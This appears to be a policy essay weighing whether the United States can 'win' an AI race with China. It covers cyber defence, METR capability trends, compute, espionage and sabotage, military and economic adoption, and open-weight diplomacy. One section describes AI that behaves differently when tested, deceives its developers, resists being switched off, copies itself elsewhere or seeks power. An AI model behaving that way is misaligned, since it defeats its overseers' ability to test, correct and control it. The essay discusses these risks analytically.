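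They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Biology looks less favourable to defenders, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than the two weeks maintainers need, on average, to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Some people are reassured that these deaths show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons, and the paper, a reply to one such argument, accepts that this hints at some stability. But two countries that could easily destroy each other may have no war dead, as long as neither attacks. Deterrence produces that kind of restraint between states, but the restraint is much less reliable once thousands of unknown groups have the weapon.

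### Whether a head start for defenders counts as winning

A lead that defenders use well benefits nearly everyone. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in Linux, the repair protects hospitals in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. The United States benefits more, because Glasswing's founding partners were mostly American companies that could secure their own products first. But this advantage is not a victory over China, because the same repairs make China safer too.

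The lead that matters here is defenders' lead over attackers, which can differ from the US lead over China. The two are similar now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, defenders would gain time, but the US lead over China would not change. Defenders would lose that time if an American company published the weights of its best model, no matter how far ahead American laboratories were in building the next model.

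Trying to beat China can also hinder defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that governments are believed to stockpile zero days for future attacks. The American and Israeli operation against Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz used four of them in Microsoft Windows. Once Glasswing's partners fix a flaw, American intelligence agencies can no longer use it against Chinese computers. A government set on winning would be tempted to keep the best discoveries secret, which would leave its own citizens exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws.

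It is still reasonable to care who leads, because somebody will reach each new capability first, and a leader that warns defenders and gives them time is better than one that immediately publishes the weights or keeps the security flaws it finds for spying. But this argument depends on how the leader behaves, so it doesn't justify cutting safeguards in order to lead. Leading also may not end the contest, since defenders need a new head start for every new capability. Toner doubts that even repeated head starts would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several threats arrived within a few years.

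## Whether a lead of a few months could still be decisive

The models people can download today are months behind the best ones. Someone who favours racing can therefore accept that dangerous capabilities have spread and still want to reach the next ones first. Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, makes this case in Palladium magazine. He writes that the advantages from atomic weapons and stealth technology eroded quickly, but that a lead in AI could grow by itself once AI systems do the research that improves them. The first country to reach that point might stay ahead permanently.

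### Decisive strategic advantage

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether a leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all its rivals, depends largely on how long it takes to go from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superiority and how far ahead of the next project it is. If the transition takes decades, a lead of a few months matters little, because several projects will go through the transition together. If it takes days, one project could finish before any other had started. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

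Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, gives reasons to expect a fast transition. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run millions of copies day and night and fit many years of progress into one. Aschenbrenner compares the military result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with far more advanced technology destroyed much of Iraq's large army while losing few of its own soldiers.

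### How large a gap a few months makes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. For METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If a follower has the horizon that the leader had some months ago, then:

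gap between their horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. The table combines that range with three doubling times. The middle one is from the trend since 2023 that METR (2026) reported in January, and the slowest is close to the 196.5 days METR found for the whole period it had measured.

| Doubling time | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag |
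|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 4.3 months | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 7 months | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold |

At the fastest pace, a follower would manage tasks of roughly 7 to 12 hours when the leader could manage 27-hour tasks. This is only an illustration, because the lag and the doubling time come from different tests. UK AISI measured hacking and METR mostly measured other software work, and AI may not improve at both at the same speed.

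METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would not change the relative gap between two models.

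Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is not always equally difficult, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models are now well past the easier range of 3 to 30 minutes.

Naam (2026) raises a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations from METR's results with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times longer than the ones OpenAI recorded. The lengths OpenAI recorded also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If real work follows the slower trend, a few months' lag creates a smaller gap than the top row of the table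 suggests.

METR also compared two models more directly in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months apart. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. A single task can't establish a general rate, but the result is close to the middle row of the table.

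A rival that needs nearly twice as long to do the same work is at a real disadvantage, but a far smaller one than Iraq faced in the Gulf War. If both sides keep improving at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A lead of a few months can become overwhelming only if progress speeds up.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI has apparently accelerated AI development, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the change.

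Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify part of this. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it believed its competitors didn't already know some of it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. If each had contributed half of the old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for doubt about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three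 times.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which gives:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI increases only the labour, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, under the simplified rule that speed grows with the square root of labour. Cotra settles on about ten times, because new ideas become harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. This is close to the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports are unreliable.

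The effect of this on a race depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is five months behind, and its research accelerates in the same way when it reaches the same level. It stays five months behind, but the leader achieves far more in those months:

| Speed of the leader's research compared with the old pace | Progress during a five-month lag, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 months' worth |
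| Twice as fast | 10 months' worth |
| Three times as fast | 15 months' worth |
| Ten times as fast | 50 months' worth |

A country could therefore fall much further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. The lag in months also grows if the follower speeds up less, for instance because it has fewer chips or weaker models to do its research with. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models it uses internally. A Chinese laboratory can't distil those models, so its researchers probably have weaker AI help than Anthropic's do.

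Whether progress keeps accelerating is a separate question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces better AI. With computing power fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if this loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR's result is good evidence that better AI supplies much more labour. It is also evidence against the strictest sceptics, who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel out any extra labour. But Davidson thinks such a shortage could still appear later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

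Judgement could be another limit. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but there is no such check for choosing a research direction. If models stay weak at it, humans will still set the pace of the most important decisions, however quickly AI does the other work.

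The case for a decisive lead is stronger than it was a year ago because AI is already accelerating some AI research. But doubling the speed of research yields ten months' worth of progress in five months, still far from the decades of difference Aschenbrenner has in mind.

### Computing power

If two countries have the same model, the one that can run many more copies of it has more power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports Epoch AI's October estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and that its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. By the same estimates, China has about 10% of the computing power but about 18% of the chips, so its average chip has little more than half the computing power of the world average. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which uses Epoch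 AI's data, lists only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction.

Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. These records can omit smuggled chips, and China's total would exclude machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's real share is therefore probably somewhat higher than 10%, but still far below the American share.

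With the same model and about seven times as much computing power, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies. These copies could search seven times as many programs for security flaws, or run seven times as many experiments. Some of that advantage is lost on work that needs coordination because, as Cotra notes, a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. Searching software for flaws is easy to divide up, so almost none of the advantage is lost there.

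However, national totals exaggerate the gap between individual laboratories. If five American companies divided the American 72% equally, each would have about 14% of the world's total. If the Chinese government put all of the country's AI chips into one project, it could come close to matching one of those companies, but it would have to give up everything else those chips do. The US government could respond by pooling American chips, but it would have to make rival companies work together.

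Export controls have probably helped keep China's share low. The Taiwanese report attributes China's weaker computing power to its reliance on less capable chips and to the export rules. But some restricted chips still reach China. Juniewicz's Epoch AI report, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since two countries can record the same trade differently.

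The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier either. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis thinks restrictions on chip sales give American companies "a handful of years", and expects that whoever has the most computing power will very likely win the race. Kimi K3 complicates that prediction, because a company in a country with a tenth of the world's AI computing power came close to the best American models. The most likely explanation is that following takes much less computing power than leading. A follower can learn from the leader's published ideas and outputs, but the experiments that produce the next advance still need computing power, and so does running the result on a large scale.

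Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Computing power is the part of a national lead that erodes least as AI capabilities spread, because data centres cannot be copied the way models can.

### Theft and sabotage

A rival doesn't have to catch up if it can steal the leader's model. Rendall and his colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in the earlier *Against racing to AGI*. One theft would not end the American advantage, because China would have far fewer chips to run the stolen model on, and at METR's pace the model would be outdated within months. But the timing of the theft could matter more than either limit. If China stole a model that could do most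 of the work of AI research, its laboratories would gain the same acceleration as the leader's, just when the leader hoped to pull away.

Francis proposes that the US government pay for the strongest models and largely keep them from the public. That would stop foreign companies from distilling them, but it would make the laboratories holding them even more valuable targets for spies.

A rival could also damage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would try to stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. It would start by spying, then hack the computers that train the rival's models, and might finally attack data centres or the power stations that supply them. Each side would know this and so hold back from seeking dominance. The paper calls the result mutual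 assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also warns that data centres may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way.

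A rival country might not detect a decisive lead, though. METR needed special access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than METR did, so the rival could attack a project that was no threat or discover the real threat too late. Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile launch is visible and its meaning is clear, whereas training runs in different data centres look much alike.

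Sabotage is a problem for supporters of racing whether or not it works. It can cancel a lead of a few months if it succeeds, but if governments come to doubt that it works, the side that is behind has more reason to consider war before the leader finishes. Taiwan, with its chip factories, would be an obvious place for such a war to start.

### From better AI to power over a rival

A country that keeps its lead still has to convert it into power. To put itself beyond challenge, the United States would have to neutralise China's nuclear forces, since even a few surviving missiles could destroy American cities. AI might help it find submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Fearon and other sceptics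 also point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

These delays are long compared with the lead. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, who expect "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the normal speed, a five-month lead would equal about four years of ordinary progress. The United States had a lead of about that length when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and it did not turn that monopoly into lasting control over the Soviet Union. The comparison is far from exact, because the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to start another war. But it shows that a country can lose a large technical advantage before it finds an acceptable way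 to use it.

Hacking is the most plausible exception, because an attack on computers needs no new factories. Francis suggests that a self-improving AI could disrupt other states' ability to train their own models, which would extend a brief lead without the leader having to defeat anybody's army. The rival could respond by disconnecting its most important systems, rebuilding from copies or retaliating with the weapons it still has. The leader's attacks would have to keep succeeding for as long as the rival kept trying.

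Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that humans, by hypothesis, can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but this difficulty also weakens any plan that depends on a decisive victory, because nobody can be confident that superintelligence would disarm China within a few months without being able to foresee what it could do.

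### Losing control of the winner's own AI

A country could overcome all these obstacles and still lose control of its own AI, which is the main concern in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they want, but they know little about why a system behaves that way. It may have learned a goal that leads to good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Frontier models can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

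An AI with the wrong goal can be dangerous without hating anybody, because more resources, more influence and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal. A superintelligent system that pursued these could deceive its developers, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to help it. How likely this is remains controversial. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

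Racing makes the danger worse because developers who disregard safety build AI faster and may overtake those who don't. A government desperate to finish first has less time for safety research, moves staff and money away from it, and keeps secret the information outsiders would need to spot mistakes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

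Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if the United States is well ahead, it can "cash in" some of its lead by pausing to get safety right, whereas a country in a close contest doesn't have time to. This is a reasonable argument for having some slack. But if the leader uses three months of a five-month lead on safety, it has only two left for whatever was supposed to make the lead decisive. It would also have to pause while its research was moving fastest and each month seemed most valuable. Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that the United States should stay ahead, which doesn't suggest a government eager to pause.

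Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing is self-defeating. A state has reason to race if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But that much power would also give rivals a reason to attack before the leader finished building it, make a loss of control catastrophic, and threaten democracy at home by concentrating power among a few people. If superintelligence would be much weaker, both these dangers and the reason to race would shrink.

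Their argument allows for an intermediate case, in which AI might give one country a lasting advantage before it is powerful enough to escape that country's control or provoke a war. Racing could then make sense. But the case for racing requires either that AI stop advancing within that range or that safety research keep up as AI becomes stronger, and getting there first is not enough to ensure either.

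Even enemies have a reason to share AI safety methods, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing a method for controlling AI might be harder if the method also made AI more useful, because sharing it would then help a rival compete.

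### Two independent arguments against racing

The argument from loss of control does not depend on capabilities spreading. Even if only two laboratories in the world could build advanced AI, nobody could steal or copy their models, and neither published anything, the two could still neglect safety to beat each other. The winner could then lose control of its AI.

The argument from dispersal does not depend on superintelligence. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, criminals could still use the models they had already downloaded, however far ahead of China the United States was. The argument from loss of control does not depend on open-weight models being harmful, so a reader can accept either argument without the other.

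| | Superintelligence is near | Superintelligence is far off |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities spread** | Both arguments apply | The argument from dispersal applies |
| **Dangerous capabilities stay contained** | The argument from loss of control applies | Neither applies, and a country could win an ordinary technological contest |

Where both apply, they also make each other worse. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A country that won the race and kept control of its own system would have to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one as long as computers kept getting cheaper.

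## Advantages that do not depend on a final victory

Being ahead in AI may be worth something even if neither country can win for good. Carmakers care about this year's sales even though none has ever won the car market permanently. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, the China analyst Dan Wang doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage but still wants the United States to come out ahead. Wang prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which includes generating more power, reviving manufacturing and getting workers to use the technology.

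The logic of this reply is sound, because most of what countries want from technology has never required exclusive control. They want stronger armies, faster growth, foreign customers and a say in how other societies use AI. The spread of AI capabilities weakens some of these advantages and strengthens others.

### Several contests, several leaders

In the Foreign Affairs essay on the myth of the AI race, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl divides the competition into separate contests: building the most advanced models, controlling computing infrastructure, influencing which technologies and standards the world uses, and putting AI into physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not automatically mean leading in the others. Kahl therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep their lead in advanced AI services, while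 Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and lead in applying AI to machines.

Kahl published this forecast in January 2026, and events since then mostly fit it. American companies still have the strongest models and most of the computing power, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kahl also worried that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would deepen the division. But Chinese models spread apparently without any such sales. Alvin Graylin's paper for the Asia Society cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s in China months later.

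Kahl and Mitre had earlier identified five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Four resemble the contests in Kahl's essay, with military and economic use counted separately. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both countries neglect safety to keep up. Neither country should want to win this race, but doing well in the other four could mean neglecting safety more.

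Graylin sorts the competition by its rules instead of by its subject:

| Type of race | What decides it | Graylin's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple race | Who reaches a benchmark first | One winner, but benchmark leads change hands monthly and bring no lasting advantage |
| Arms race | Secrecy and denial | AI spreads too widely and changes too fast for anyone to contain it |
| Innovation race | Many rounds of invention | Many countries can win, for example in robotics or clean energy |
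| Platform race | Whose products others build on | It never ends, and adoption decides who does well |

Graylin divides the two countries too neatly, placing the United States mostly in simple and arms races and China increasingly in innovation and platform races. The White House also wants the world to use American technology, and American companies run many of the cloud services that Graylin would count as platforms. Graylin also says that Chinese companies publish their weights for their own commercial reasons. Alibaba wants cloud customers, DeepSeek wants to attract researchers, and MiniMax wants developers to build on its models. China may therefore be doing well in a platform race without having planned to enter one.

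Graylin also compares the commercial rivalry to the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing superintelligence by itself while China collects the smaller gains from practical AI. But the comparison holds only if neither country can build superintelligence alone, which supporters of racing deny. American companies also collect the smaller gains, since they sell their current models while they work on the next ones.

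### Military use

A recent war shows that having the newest AI model can matter little to a military. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Graylin cites reports that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old. Newer models existed, but the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify one for national security work.

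Open-weight models have recently followed closed ones by about three to seven months. If the lag was similar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good at least a year before the campaign. The United States' advantage therefore came from things Iran could not download, including sensors to supply data, software to combine it, trained staff, and aircraft and missiles to act on the results.

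Both armies find this work difficult. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow American adoption. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reports that many US Army units are not organised to do so. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes integration as the key to the Chinese army's plans for AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds many requests from the Chinese army to suppliers for software that combines data and speeds up decisions, including decisions about targets.

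It is unclear whether the US or Chinese military is integrating AI faster. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage because the state requires civilian companies to share technology with the military. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays. But neither point shows how well the resulting systems work, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little combat evidence to judge by. With less testing, its military might get better AI sooner, or it might get AI that fails in combat.

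The spread of AI capabilities still narrows the American advantage. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of Chinese military procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. This is a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement website posts every day, but it shows that the army is using models anyone can download. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

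Adversaries can copy the reasoning of the public models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems, as Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. But distilling Claude does not give China the Pentagon's data or its trained staff.

Hacking is the main exception. A model that can find a flaw and write the attack does much of the hacking itself, so a few months' lead in models matters more in cyber operations than on a battlefield. The advantage also disappears sooner, because a rival needs much less beyond a comparable model to catch up.

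### Economic growth

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he calls AI a general-purpose technology, meaning it keeps improving, has uses in nearly every industry, and yields its full benefits only after those industries invent ways to use it. A country that adopts such a technology widely becomes more productive, grows faster for decades, and can turn its wealth into military and political influence.

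Ding bases this on past industrial revolutions. Between 1870 and 1914, the United States rose past Britain and Germany. It spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every branch of industry, though it did not dominate the major inventions in electricity and chemicals. In a South China Morning Post interview, *Why diffusion, not innovation, is the secret to victory* (2026), Ding adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States had spread it more widely by 1970. Even in the United States, electricity raised productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo.

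Ding calls this kind of competition a "diffusion marathon" and contrasts it with the "innovation sprint" towards AGI. Ding says this competition has no obvious finish line, unlike an actual marathon. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) sets out Ding's strategy for competing in it.

Which country is ahead in adopting AI depends on the measure. In 2024 Ding saw a large gap between what Chinese laboratories could build and what Chinese businesses used. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. Ding also blamed censorship rules and a shortage of skilled staff. Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a later Microsoft estimate that also puts the United States ahead,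 with 26.3% of working-age Americans using AI in November 2025, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China still had more users because of its larger population, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States.

Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) disagrees, arguing that China may already be years ahead in putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. But many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI, so that figure reflects China's factory automation more than its use of AI. Most likely, Americans are ahead in personal and office use and China in heavy industry, roughly the divided outcome Kahl predicted.

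The spread of AI capabilities helps economies that are good at adopting them. Ding's test is whether breakthroughs reach small businesses in Qinghai or Iowa, and businesses in both places can download the same model. Differences in growth will then depend more on skills, electricity and management. One country's gain need not be the other's loss, because a hospital in Ohio that uses AI well does no harm to a hospital in Chengdu. But if AI makes both economies grow equally fast, neither government gains power relative to the other, even though both populations are richer.

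Some Americans see free models as an economic attack. Chan's *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) says that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared, and The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) names Airbnb and Coinbase among the users. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* argues that China removes the profit that makes reaching the frontier worthwhile.

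This argument equates the interests of American AI companies with those of the whole country. When Airbnb pays less for AI, an American company gains, even if another loses a sale. The country loses only if AI companies' lower profits stop investment worth more than the savings. That could happen, but The Free Press puts American spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $700 billion, so cheap Chinese models have evidently not stopped that investment yet.

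Ding's theory also has a limit that people who cite it against racing often leave out. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that measures of innovation may rightly come first when the question is military power or control of supply chains. Long-term growth won't help a country that loses a war before that growth arrives.

### Whose models the world uses

David Sacks, whom Kahl and Mitre quote, says the United States wins if 80% of the world uses American technology and loses if 80% uses Chinese technology. China is ahead in the adoption of open models. By late 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, and Chinese models made up more than 45% of downloads among leading open models.

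Developers also adapt Qwen more than any other model family. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from it in March 2026. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, put the figure at over 150,000 by November, against 83,000 for Google's models. These counts are rough. Graylin had reported more than 180,000 for Qwen months before Munga's lower figure, and many derived models may have no users. The counts also leave out closed models, where American companies are strongest.

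Munga's study of Africa shows why developers choose Chinese models and how easily they can leave them. A developer in Uganda built Sunflower, a multilingual language model, on Qwen 3. The Chinese state outlet 国际在线, summarising New York Times reporting in *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), describes a coffee grower who uses Sunflower to discuss crops and farm management. Developers told the Times that using a Chinese open model was like owning a house, while paying for an American closed one was like renting. They cared about cost, control of their data and whether a model ran on modest hardware, and few needed the most advanced one. The state outlet had a strong incentive to select the flattering parts, but Munga gives similar reasons for the shift.

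For newer work, however, Sunflower's developer used Google's open-weight Gemma. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run and fit on phones. They also handle both text and speech, and speech matters where many people cannot read well. Using a Chinese or an American model had not made the developer loyal to either country. Munga concludes that developers are choosing what China offers, and might choose differently if American companies offered competitive products.

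*The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* describes how African governments also combine American start-ups and technical innovation with Chinese infrastructure and training in agriculture. Neither country is likely to reach 80% of a market in which customers mix suppliers like this.

Closed models give their home government more control over foreign users, but using that control can drive those users away. In 2026 the US government hurriedly tried to keep Anthropic's Fable from everyone except American citizens, and the model was unavailable worldwide for three weeks. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that this led many companies to examine how much they relied on individual labs and to try open-weight models.

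### Influence from models given away

A country that releases open-weight models gains influence by sharing capabilities it could have kept to itself. As Chinese models spread more widely, China's capabilities become less exclusive.

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Sharma (2026) explains that the influence comes from what users need after they download a model. They can keep the file for good, but they will want the next version, and they need chips, cloud services and engineers to run the current one. Alibaba gives Qwen away to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since K3's release. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day.

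Sharma compares this with how Huawei and ZTE built telephone networks in poorer countries. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks has also been expensive. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished.

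Models are easier to replace than telephone masts, as Sharma partly accepts. A ministry can retrain its system on an American model within months, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Sharma calls the dependence on Chinese models shallow today but warns that it could deepen if engineers build up skills and software around them. Sunflower's move to Gemma suggests this had not yet happened in at least one place where Chinese models were popular.

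Beijing faces a dilemma because it could use its position as a supplier only by withholding what it supplies. Hsu, in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula*, writes that Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some of the most advanced models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Xi Jinping expressed both sides of the dilemma in a July speech, urging the audience to encourage open source and calling for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

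If Beijing restricts new releases, it may regain some exclusivity but lose the reputation for reliability that made Chinese models attractive. Its influence would fade as the models already downloaded became outdated, but any dangerous capabilities in them would remain available.

### Political values and who leads

Many people who want the United States to lead worry about what China would do with the power. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the two countries compete in technology because they want different world orders, and that AI increases their power to shape one. Dario Amodei has made a similar case for democracies reaching AGI first. Kahl and Mitre fear that cheap Chinese systems will spread surveillance, censorship and propaganda to developing countries that American companies neglect.

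There is some reason to worry about how the models themselves answer political questions. The blogger Tseng asked several models what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Qwen and DeepSeek gave noticeably different answers from the others. One question on a personal blog is weak evidence, but the result fits the strict Chinese rules on political content that Ding describes. People who have the weights can train a model to answer differently, just as they can remove its refusals to help with hacking. Most won't bother, though, and someone who asks a farming app about coffee may never learn how it would answer a political question. Foreign users of a closed American model can't retrain the original, so they must accept the values its developer chose.

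An American lead at the frontier would do less to prevent surveillance, because a police force that wants to read citizens' messages doesn't need the best model in the world. It can download an American open-weight model if no Chinese one is available.

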